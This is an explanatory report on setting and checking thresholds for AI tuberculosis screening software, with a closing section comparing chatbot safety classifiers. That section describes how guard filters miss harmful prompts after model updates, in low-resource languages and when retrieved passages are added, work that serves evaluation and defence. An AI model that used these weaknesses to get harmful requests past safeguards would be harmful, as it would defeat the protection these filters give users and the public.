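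After the change, the yield fell by 14%. A programme can use the earlier data to predict how the new threshold alone should have affected the yield.

| | Threshold 28, observed | Threshold 32, predicted | Threshold 32, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 32.6% | about 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Share of tests positive | 15.2% | 18.3% | 17.4% |
| Yield | 4.9% | about 4.8% | 4.2% |

The fall in yield could be due to chance (p is about 0.06). But the two-point gap in the flag rate is larger than chance would normally produce among this many people, so something besides the threshold probably changed. The team may have moved to neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis, or already found many of the cases in the places it revisited. The images could also have changed in a way that lowered everyone's scores, in which case the software was missing more people than before. The published counts aren't enough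 to distinguish these explanations. The share of positive tests rose from 15.2% to 17.4%, so a manager who looked only at that figure would have thought the programme was doing better.

The Manila data can show how many known cases the programme would miss if it raised the threshold from a level at which it has been testing people. They can also set an upper limit on the software's sensitivity. At a threshold of 60, which Carnimeo and colleagues give as the manufacturer's recommendation, the software would have missed 88 of the 340 known cases, so its sensitivity could not have been above 74%.

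These results can't show how many people with tuberculosis scored below 28. If 0.5% of the 5,386 people not flagged at that threshold had the disease, the project missed 27 cases and its sensitivity was 94%. If 2% did, it missed 108 and its sensitivity was 78%. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32, but these count only people above the threshold. Raising the threshold can't increase true sensitivity in the same group of people.

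The project may already have data on some of the cases the software missed, because its rules allowed people with symptoms to have a sputum test whatever their score. The published results don't separate these people from the rest. Their results also wouldn't reveal missed cases among people without symptoms, who made up 26% of cases in the Philippines' 2016 survey.

Staff opinion also influenced the threshold. The research team interviewed ten health workers and five managers and officials. One interviewee rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100, because some images it passed clearly showed something. Radiologists could overrule the software and send such people for a test, but this safeguard can't catch disease that the radiologists also miss. Other interviewees accepted missed cases because a person who was really ill would keep having symptoms and come back. That argument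 is weaker in Tondo than in most places, because interviewees also described people who come to work in the port and soon move on. This is why the project wanted laboratory results quickly.

Setting the threshold by the flag rate has another weakness. If tuberculosis became more common in Tondo, the software would flag more people, and staff would be under pressure to raise the threshold to stay within the laboratory's limit, just when each test had become more valuable. It would be better to expand the laboratory, and the project did some of this too, buying two more Xpert machines and hiring technicians.

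### Reading the indicators together

Each indicator can mislead by itself, so a programme should look at the number flagged and the number confirmed together, for the same number of people screened. The table starts from 1,000 people flagged and 50 confirmed per 10,000 screened, and assumes that everyone flagged has a test.

| Flagged | Confirmed | Tests per case | Likely explanation | What to check first |
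|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | Starting point | |
| 1,500 | 50 | 30 | More false alarms, from older people, old scars or higher scores | Ages and past tuberculosis; any new machine or software version |
| 600 | 42 | 14 | Lower scores, a raised threshold or healthier people | Stored images, scored again; tests on people just below the threshold |
| 1,045 | 100 | 10 | Tuberculosis twice as common | Where the team has been screening |
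| 1,000 | 35 | 29 | Less tuberculosis, milder disease or a laboratory problem | Laboratory controls and sample quality |

The third row may show the software missing more cases, even though the fall from 20 tests per case found to 14 looks like an improvement. If the people screened are the same as before, the programme has saved 400 tests but missed eight more cases, or one for every 50 tests saved. If 60 of the 10,000 had tuberculosis, sensitivity has fallen from 83% to 70%.

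The same counts could also arise with no loss of sensitivity if there were less tuberculosis and fewer people with damaged lungs. The fall from 50 to 42 cases could be chance too, since it is well within normal variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, a programme would need to screen about 113,000 people in each period. Delhi screened 168,568 people in nine months, so even a programme that large would need more than a year to cover both periods.

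Changes in the flag rate are much easier to see. A programme that screens 1,000 people in a week and normally flags 100 would usually flag between 81 and 119, so a drop to 60 would be obvious within that week. It therefore makes sense to check the flag rate and the spread of scores weekly, separately for each machine, and the yield over much longer periods. Programmes should also check as soon as they change equipment. Reither and colleagues had to choose their thresholds again at the start of their trial because the scores depended heavily on the X-ray equipment.

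A programme also needs to record how many flagged people complete the test. In Delhi 91.7% did. If that fell to 70%, confirmed cases would drop by about a quarter with no change in the software or the disease.

### Testing a random sample of the people who were not flagged

To measure missed cases directly, a programme can test the sputum of randomly chosen unflagged people. The choice has to be random because staff would otherwise pick people who look ill, and the programme would learn little about everyone else. One simple method is to decide in advance to request a sample from everyone whose registration number ends in certain digits.

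Suppose a share q of unflagged people have tuberculosis that the test can detect. The chance that n randomly chosen people all test negative is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding no cases:

q ≈ 3 / n

If none of 3,000 unflagged people tests positive, the programme can therefore be fairly confident that no more than 0.1% of unflagged people have the disease. Even that small a share could include many missed cases, because there are so many unflagged people. The table applies the formula to a programme that, for every 10,000 people screened, flags 1,000 and confirms the disease in 50. It uses the example price of $13 a test from WHO's toolkit.

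| People tested, all negative | Upper limit on the share with tuberculosis | Most cases missed per 10,000 screened | Lowest sensitivity | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 90 | 36% | $3,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 65% | $13,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 85% | $39,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | 95% | $130,000 |

An audit of 300 people is therefore nearly useless here, even if every test is negative. An audit of 3,000 could settle a question like Uganda's. It would find about three cases if 0.1% of the people who scored below 0.1 had tuberculosis, and about nine if 0.3% did. A programme that chose the higher figure when it found six or more cases, and otherwise the lower, would be right about nine times out of ten.

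A sample of 3,000 people would still not measure sensitivity precisely. Finding three cases among them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.02% to 0.29%, so sensitivity in the programme in the table could be anywhere from 66% to 96%.

The sputum test's errors matter more in an audit than in routine work. If the test detects 69% of cases, as in WHO's pooled studies, finding no cases among 3,000 people means that up to about 0.15% could still have tuberculosis. A test that gives false positives for one healthy person in 1,000 would produce about three positives in 3,000 people even if nobody was ill, as many as an audit would find if 0.1% had the disease. Any positive result therefore needs a second sample, preferably with a culture.

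The audit also uses tests that could have found more cases elsewhere. In Uganda, 3,000 tests would have found about 36 people with tuberculosis among those who scored between 0.1 and 0.49, but only three to nine among those who scored below 0.1. If a programme with a threshold of 0.5 audited only the middle group, it would overlook the much larger group below 0.1, which could contain as many missed cases or more. A better compromise is to test the middle group at a higher rate and weight the results to correct for this, but in the Ugandan data that would reduce the margin of error by only about 15%.

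A programme can make the audit affordable by spreading it out. If it screens 100,000 people and flags 10% of them, it already runs 10,000 tests, and testing one in every 30 unflagged people adds 3,000. Programmes too small for this could check tuberculosis registers for unflagged people who are diagnosed in the following months, which costs very little where screening and health records are linked. But registers only include people who later reach a clinic. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite models in which half of people with symptomless tuberculosis recover without developing symptoms, so a register would omit many of the cases that the software missed.

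## What can central approval settle, and what must be checked on site?

Central approval can show that one version of a product separates sick people from healthy people about as well as its competitors. It can't settle which threshold a district should use, because that depends on the district's own patients and machines. It also provides little evidence about the next version, so someone has to keep testing the software after approval, often in places that can't easily afford it.

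### How WHO chose six products

WHO based its 2021 recommendation on three products. Within a few years all three had newer versions and many competitors, so in 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent assessment. FIND, a Geneva organisation that evaluates diagnostic tests, ran the assessment, and a WHO advisory group considered the results in January 2025. That June, WHO announced that six products met its standards for screening people aged 15 and over, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of the announcement.

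The announcement doesn't name the six, but Codlin and colleagues mention in their film study that one is Genki. WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), includes FIND's report, which gives separate results for screening in communities and in health facilities. Combining them would have hidden the difference between early and advanced disease that makes clinic thresholds fail in villages.

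The 2021 guideline had already required new products to do at least as well as the original three, according to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*. Unlike a fixed standard, a relative one stays fair if the test images are unusually hard, because the old and new products both do worse on them.

But the result of even a fair comparison may not hold everywhere. CAD4TB had the best overall result in the seven-country study, but an earlier analysis found that qXR did clearly better in Tanzania, so a buyer there who relied on the overall result would have chosen the weaker of the two.

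### Why developers don't get the test images

*FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2025) describes FIND's collection of almost 20,000 chest X-rays from five WHO regions. FIND doesn't share the images with developers, and it removes their access to the platform during an evaluation.

A company that had the images could train its software on them. The software might then do well because it had learned the right answers for those people, and its results would be weak evidence of how well it works for anyone else.

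Keeping the images secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because test results also reveal information about them. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of its software, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and the test includes 138 people with tuberculosis. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best result will probably be 94% or 95% by chance alone. Real versions tend to miss the same people, so the effect would be smaller, but evaluators still have a good reason to limit attempts and add new images.

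Secrecy also limits what buyers can check. Arentz and Ruhwald's description omits the number of images per site and the ages and other characteristics of the people imaged, so a programme can't use it to check whether the collection includes many people like those it screens.

The researchers who compared 12 products in Ho Chi Minh City instead gave the companies the patients' test results for training. That may have improved the products, but the same images are not a fair test of those companies' later versions.

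Like FIND, the Stop TB Partnership evaluates commercial products centrally, using a private archive of 30,957 X-rays. Four projects collected the X-rays between 2015 and 2020, so tests on the archive can't show how the software performs on images from X-ray machines that came out later.

### What a pass leaves open

A product can pass a test on a mixed collection of images and still fail in some of the places that supplied them. Suppose the people with tuberculosis in a test collection come from two kinds of place, and their scores follow bell curves like those in the earlier example. The first kind supplies 70% of the cases, and their average score is 2. In the second, the disease is milder and the average score is 1.5.

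At a threshold of 0.53, the software detects 90% of all cases and so meets a 90% target. But it detects 93% of cases in the first kind of place and only 83% in the second. A district of the second kind that used this threshold would miss 17 of every 100 people with tuberculosis.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that central testing does not replace local checks. They report that the WHO recommends short studies of routine screening to confirm that the chosen threshold reaches its sensitivity target and to measure how many laboratory tests it leads to. A short study can measure the number of laboratory tests well, but where tuberculosis is rare it usually can't confirm sensitivity, because too few of the people tested will have the disease.

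Central approval also goes out of date as the software changes. The panel for WHO's 2021 guideline reviewed its evidence in 2020, and the advisory group didn't meet to consider a new set of products until January 2025. Delft Imaging released version 7 of CAD4TB in 2021. For much of that period, programmes had to rely on separate academic studies to find out how newer versions differed from the ones WHO had assessed. These studies can be slow too. The first independent comparison of two versions of Lunit's software, by Codlin and colleagues, came in 2025.

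### Prequalification adds a check on the manufacturer

On September 25, 2026, WHO (2026) announced that it was extending its prequalification programme to tuberculosis screening software. Prequalification is WHO's assessment of whether a health product meets international standards of quality, safety and performance. UN agencies, donors, procurement organisations and national authorities use the resulting list as a reference, according to Europa Press' *La OMS amplía su programa de precalificación de dispositivos médicos con anticonceptivos* (2026).

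The software assessments are still a pilot. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, only products that have already passed WHO's policy assessment can apply, so the new step adds to the 2025 evaluation rather than replacing it.

A draft specification from February 2024, WHO's *Screening and triage of TB using computer aided detection software* (2024), sets out what manufacturers would have to submit. The final requirements may differ, but the draft addresses several of the problems described in earlier sections:

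- The manufacturer must identify the exact version of the software and its release date. The version it tested should match the one it sells, or it must justify the difference.
- It must list the changes between versions. If it relies on a study of an older version, it must explain why the changes don't affect the results.
- Its data must be consistent with the patients in every country where it sells the product.
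- The software should recognise images that are too poor to read and warn the user.

These rules would make it much harder for a company to change its software without telling anyone. How well they protect patients depends on what WHO accepts as a justification. After an update like the one from CAD4TB 6 to 7, a company could argue that the old studies, if anything, understated the new version's accuracy. That would be true of the AUC, but the old threshold would no longer be safe to use.

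The draft also requires manufacturers to report safety incidents and calculate how often they occur in each country. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. Missed cases usually go unnoticed, so software with very low sensitivity can still have a very low incident rate.

The draft accepts only original digital X-ray files, which could exclude some of the poorest clinics. It does so because common photo formats such as JPEG can lose important detail. The draft would therefore not cover Genki's reading of photographs of film. The film study gives this rule some support, since photographs caused more false alarms. But a clinic with no digital machine can't produce the required files, and Codlin and colleagues suggest that photographs could bring the software to places with little digital equipment.

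WHO explicitly leaves it to health ministries and programme managers to determine whether the software helps in a particular population, and they would need separate studies to find out. The specification also isn't meant for procurement, and buyers set their own terms. The Global Drug Facility has a call open until December 31, 2026 to preselect suppliers of the software, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026).

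### How regulators treat updates

Regulators in the United States and the European Union have both tried approving some software changes in advance. Companies would release improvements slowly or not at all if every update needed a full new approval, but the original approval would soon mean very little if they could make any update without one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls its version a predetermined change control plan. A 2022 law gave the agency clear authority to approve such plans, and it published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. The guidance allows changes that differ between sites, which could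 in principle include local thresholds.

The value of a plan like this depends on how it tests the new version. Suppose a company promises to release an update only if the AUC doesn't fall. CAD4TB 7 and Lunit 3.9 would both pass, but a programme that kept its old threshold could miss many more cases with CAD4TB 7 and need many more laboratory tests with Lunit 3.9. A better plan would also require the company to run the old and new versions on the same images, at the thresholds its customers use, and tell them how many decisions changed.

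In the EU, medical software has to meet the rules for medical devices, and manufacturers generally need approval for significant changes to a certified product. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs outside certification. These duties include managing risks, checking data quality and monitoring the product after sale. As in the US, changes that the manufacturer specified at the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

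Most of those duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

These rules matter beyond the US and Europe because WHO's draft accepts American and European certificates as evidence that a manufacturer has proper quality controls. A country with a small regulator may in practice depend on American or European decisions about patients quite unlike its own.

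### When a hospital checked the developer's figures

The best-known case of a local check contradicting a developer comes from a different area of medicine. Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

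In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital, where its AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Part of the gap came from which scores each side counted. The Michigan team used only scores from before sepsis began, because a later warning is much less useful. When they also included scores from the three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors had often started treatment, and the model could use signs of it, such as orders for antibiotics. So even if the developer's figures were accurate, a hospital could learn very little from them about whether the alerts would help.

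Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital as a real deployment would require. This is a fair point about the threshold, but changing the threshold can't raise an AUC of 0.63. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and changed its definition of when sepsis begins. The company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

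The case is strong evidence against relying on a developer's own numbers, but weaker evidence against central evaluation, because no independent body had tested the model before hospitals bought it. An evaluator that required scores from before sepsis began could have found the same problem years earlier.

### Should local checks replace central ones?

Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in Nature Medicine in 2023 that recurring local validation should replace external validation of medical AI. In their view, good results at a few outside hospitals don't show that a model will work at another hospital, or that it will still work next year. They want each hospital to test a model before using it and regularly afterward, much as software companies keep testing a product after release.

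The tuberculosis evidence strongly supports their premise. Thresholds have failed to carry over between countries, between clinics and villages, and between versions of the same product. Their conclusion is harder to apply to screening, because it depends on easily finding out who was sick. A hospital can check its records to see which patients developed sepsis, whether or not the model raised an alert, but a screening programme usually has no such record for the people it didn't flag.

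Small local studies can also give false reassurance. Suppose the software catches 80% of tuberculosis cases in a district, and the local team tests it on 30 people with the disease. The team has about a one-in-eight chance of measuring a sensitivity of 90% or more. At 1% prevalence, finding those 30 people would still take around 3,000 laboratory tests, which would cost $39,000 at the price in WHO's toolkit.

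A stronger central evaluator would avoid much of this duplication. It can compare every product on the same images, repeat the comparison when a new version comes out, and employ statisticians a district couldn't afford. It can also refuse to list a product, which gives it far more influence over a company than any single clinic has. But it can't X-ray a district's patients on the district's machines.

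A country can do some of the work between these two levels. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (2025) tested CAD4TB version 7 on 1,012 X-rays, as part of a project to build a test collection from the Thai population. A national collection like this can serve many programmes, and the college can reuse it to test other products and later versions.

Districts could save a lot of money by sharing calibration studies. Under the toolkit's assumptions, a full study at 1% prevalence costs about $179,000 in laboratory tests, so 50 districts each running one would spend about $9 million. If the country instead ran four studies, for example in city clinics, rural vans, prisons and mining areas, the tests would cost about $720,000. Each district could then start from the threshold for the most similar setting and monitor its own flag rate.

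Doing this in the 30 countries with the most tuberculosis would cost about $21.5 million in tests, about a ninth of the $193 million the Global Fund spent on rolling out AI-read X-rays between 2021 and 2025. The estimate leaves out staff and X-rays, but many of the settings would have a higher prevalence and need far fewer tests. Donors could therefore probably afford it, even though most districts could not. It would make sense for donors who pay for the software to also pay for checking it, especially in the poorest programmes.

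Some checks have to be done locally, whatever the central evaluator does, because only the programme can see that its flag rate has changed since a new machine arrived, or that people are no longer completing their sputum tests. These checks cost little. Rescoring stored images after an update usually does too, but Nguyen and colleagues note that some suppliers charge for each image read, so a programme should ask for free rescoring in its contract.

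### Who gets to adjust the software?

Pierre-Marie David and colleagues raise a different objection in *Tweaking algorithms* (Digital Health, 2024). They treat adjusting tuberculosis software as a political matter as well as a technical one, and question who has the power to do it.

The question is political because, under the cost rule from earlier, any threshold implies a view about how many wasted tests are worth accepting to find one more person with tuberculosis. Neither a manufacturer nor a central evaluator has special knowledge of that, yet programmes have to go through the manufacturer to change a threshold.

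In the Manila project, health workers and managers helped decide the threshold. Carnimeo also interviewed community leaders and people who came for screening there, in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*. They had mixed views on whether the technology was reliable, and wanted it to fit local health needs.

Local control has risks too. A programme under pressure to save money could quietly raise its threshold, and the people it then missed would not know. A reasonable arrangement would let the programme change the threshold but require it to record each change, the reason for it and the number of cases it expects to miss as a result.

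## Do general-purpose AI systems fail in the same way?

The filters that companies place around chatbots fail in much the same way as tuberculosis software. When a change makes their threshold badly wrong, they often still rank harmful text above harmless text. Researchers have tested general models on X-rays less thoroughly, and found some errors that no threshold could fix.

A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on a model trained on a broad range of text and images. Users describe in words what they want it to do. Tuberculosis software, by contrast, does one task and returns one number. Most of what a chatbot does involves no score or threshold, so the closest comparison is with one component, the safety classifier.

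### Filters that score text

A safety classifier, or guard, scores how harmful a user's request or the chatbot's reply looks. The system blocks text that scores at or above a threshold. Many guards are language models themselves. A probe is a type of guard that needs less computation because it uses a simple formula to calculate the score from the chatbot's internal activity as it processes the text. A guard's sensitivity is the share of harmful texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags.

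In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied how probes perform after the model underneath them is updated. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They used the same test prompts before and after, as researchers do when they run two versions of tuberculosis software on stored X-rays. The table shows the largest rise in false alarms, followed by the four cases in which a finished chat model was replaced by its successor.

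| Update | False alarms multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged: before, after | AUC: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, raw model to chat model | 17 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Llama 3 chat to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen 2 chat to 2.5 | 1.0 | 74%, 70% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Phi-3 chat to 3.5 | 1.2 | 73%, 74% | 0.978, 0.977 |

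In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives a multiplier of 17 rather than 15 because its multipliers are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data. The second row is more dangerous because the probe missed 63 of every 100 harmful prompts instead of 26, while false alarms almost disappeared, so users would have had less to complain about. The move from version 6 to version 7 of CAD4TB had the same effect on programmes that kept their old threshold.

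The change was almost entirely a score shift. The AUC moved by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests, and resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to the target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim report the result.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, but most of those tests replaced a raw model with a chat model, and few operators would make that change to a system with a working filter. In the other nine tests, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

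Thresholds also differ between models built for the same job. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold between them. When one of the six used another model's threshold, it lost 28 points on F1, a 100-point score that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly.

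### New topics, languages and speakers

A threshold can fail when the model stays the same but the texts change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested AI-agent filters that measure how similar two texts are. On 192 harmless replies from each of two models, the chosen threshold produced no false alarms. On new kinds of request and document, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. Chance can't explain the increase, because if the new texts had resembled the old ones, a threshold with no false alarms in 192 replies would very probably have kept the rate below 1.6%. The new harmless texts differed from the old ones, much as a healthy population with more lung scars differs from one with fewer.

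In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran guards on a new subject, using cases from 20 areas of regulation such as data protection and finance. They then chose new thresholds from small samples of labelled cases.

| Detector | AUC | F1 at its own threshold | F1 at a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
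| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| General language model asked to judge (8B) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Qwen3Guard ranked cases well, but its threshold was useless for this job. The gains in the table are smaller than they look, because flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 if half the cases are violations. Two of the guards scored below that even with new thresholds. The rankings are also less impressive than they look. A program that only counted words reached 0.896 on the same benchmark, so the guards may have been responding to the vocabulary of wrongdoing.

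A change of language can shift scores in the same way as a new X-ray machine. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open chat models from 2024 on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% in six languages with very little, including Yoruba, Khmer and Amharic.

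The researchers then scored how harmful each request was, using a direction in the models' internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in the well-resourced languages. This direction still separated them in the other six languages, mostly with AUCs above 0.85, but harmful requests scored lower there. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold for a classifier using this score.

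That only partly resembles a score shift, because some languages also had weaker separation, and whether a chatbot refuses does not depend only on whether this score passes a cut-off. When the researchers artificially raised the score, the models refused many more harmful requests but still answered some.

The direction of the shift also varies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how guards can learn to score text as more harmful merely because it is in a non-Latin script, much as an X-ray network can learn to recognise the machine that took the image. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports cases where English was the least safe language, so an operator can't assume that every other language needs a lower threshold.

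The performance of guard models, which check a chatbot's replies for harmful content, also varies with the chatbot that wrote them. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 60 on replies from Llama 2 and 91 on replies from Starling. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, ranged from 17% to 37% depending on the chatbot.

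Part of this may be due to prevalence alone. Suppose a guard flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. If half the replies are harmful, its F1 is 0.92. If 5% are, its F1 falls to 0.63, even though both rates are unchanged. Llama 2 had a reputation for refusing a lot, which would leave few harmful replies to find, and most of the guards had their lowest F1 on it. Studies that compare guards by F1 alone can't show whether a guard has got worse or harmful text has become rarer.

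### General models on chest X-rays

The test closest to tuberculosis screening is in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), which examined four models trained on pairs of images and text. Three specialise in medicine, and the fourth, OpenCLIP, is general-purpose. The study set each model's threshold to catch 95% of tuberculosis cases in one collection of X-rays, then applied that threshold to collections from Montgomery County in the United States and Shenzhen in China.

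| Model | Montgomery: sensitivity, specificity | Shenzhen: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 97%, 86% | 93%, 76% |
| MedSigLIP | 91%, 94% | 87%, 75% |
| BioMedCLIP | 88%, 74% | 85%, 53% |
| OpenCLIP (general) | 93%, 8% | 98%, 4% |

The three medical models also lost sensitivity, but by at most 10 points, compared with the 26 that CAD4TB lost between Dhaka and South Africa. However, these collections mostly test whether a model can tell tuberculosis from normal lungs, which is easier than telling it from old scars. The images are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

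OpenCLIP failed differently. The study counts it as having kept its sensitivity target in Shenzhen, but it did so by flagging 96% of the people without tuberculosis. A programme using it would gain little over sending everyone to the laboratory. Moving the threshold would help little, because a model that has to flag nearly everybody to catch 95% of cases can hardly distinguish people with tuberculosis from those without it at that level of sensitivity. OpenCLIP is also a much simpler system than a current chatbot, so its result is weak evidence about the best general models.

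Researchers have tested chatbots more broadly on other chest conditions. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* tested three of them on tubes and catheters. They were fairly good at detecting a breathing tube, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of up to 90%. They did no better than guessing at whether a device was in the wrong position, which is what endangers the patient. Two radiologists scored higher on every task. The chatbots' results changed when the researchers used images from a second collection or reworded the question.

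Age affected the accuracy of general-purpose models at least as much as it affects that of tuberculosis software. In *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation*, ChatGPT-4o recognised a collapsed lung in all three of its attempts for 69.6% of patients over 12, but for only 20.8% of younger children. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 had similar gaps. The study included only 24 children, and developers have since replaced all three models, so the direction of the gaps matters more than the exact figures. Among the older patients, ChatGPT-4o found 81.6% of large collapses but only 42.2% of small ones, much as screening software misses early disease.

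In a larger comparison of more recent models, *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) put 4,500 questions about X-rays from equal numbers of men and women to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their prompts asked for a yes or a no. A doctor might use a chatbot this way, but users can't see or adjust the model's threshold for answering yes. A clinic therefore can't lower the threshold to miss fewer cases, and the AUC is just the average of sensitivity and specificity.

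A chatbot can also answer without relying on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared general models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL with language models that received only text. Tuberculosis software avoids this particular failure because the image is its only input.

Adapting a general model to the task helps. In *PaliGemma-CXR*, Musinguzi, Murindanyi and Katumba (2025) further trained a general image-and-text model on tuberculosis X-rays and reached 90.3% accuracy. Dedicated products have reached sensitivities of 86–91% in African settings where tuberculosis is common, according to *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*. The two figures aren't comparable, because accuracy depends on the share of test images that show disease. A fair comparison would test both kinds of system on the same people, with sputum results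 for everyone.

### Between the benchmark and real use

Safety benchmarks usually test a guard on the question alone. Many deployed chatbots first look up documents and add them to the question, so the guard reads those as well. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful questions. The passages reversed the verdicts of five guards in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 24% for the worst guard. Nearly three-quarters of the reversals made a correct verdict wrong. Adding a single passage caused most of the effect.

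Good results in one role didn't carry over to another, either. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five models when reading questions and the least stable when reading replies.

Chatbots also give different answers to the same question at different times, and an average score does not show this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants.

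Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because each family was based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. But someone who relies on a model every day needs it to be right repeatedly, and for weaker models the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time was as large as 80 percentage points.

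Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. That is a bad sign for reading X-rays, though finding a shadow on a lung is a different skill from counting mugs.

### Does broad training help, and can one just tell the model?

There is good reason to expect general models to cope better than tuberculosis software, because their training data is far more varied and an operator can describe the local situation to them.

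Safeguards don't inevitably weaken outside English, and there is evidence that broad training helps. *CREST* (2025) presents a guard model trained on a few widely used languages that performed well in many others. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.88 across 11 Indian languages, with little variation between them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multi-language testing exercise, found safeguards only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though the gap varied with the type of harm. Even in Aziz and colleagues' six hardest languages, Gemma 2 refused 70% of harmful requests, while Llama 3.1 refused 33%.

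These results are weaker evidence about thresholds. IndicGuard's developers infer a stable threshold from similar F1 scores on requests and replies. But with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, an F1 of 0.88 can mean catching 80% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones, or catching 95% and wrongly flagging 21%. Similar F1 scores could therefore hide a large shift in both rates.

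The X-ray evidence has a similar gap. *Multimodal Learning with Privileged Report Supervision for Generalizable Tuberculosis Detection* found that training a model on radiologists' reports as well as images raised the number of cases it detected in an outside collection from 121 to 143 out of 200, which still left 28% undetected. Everyone in the collection had tuberculosis, so the new model may have become better at recognising the disease or may just have flagged more people.

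A more distinctive advantage of general-purpose systems is that users can describe the setting to them in words, which is not possible with CAD4TB. In the table of regulatory cases above, the general language model did well at its own threshold and gained nothing from a new one. The best direct test is *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which built test questions from AI regulations in 13 language settings and rewrote the harmful ones to sound like official enquiries. Qwen3Guard's 8B version, which had scored an F1 of 0.85 on an older multilingual benchmark, flagged 4% of the rewritten harmful requests. The model gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each request, flagged 72% with almost no false alarms.

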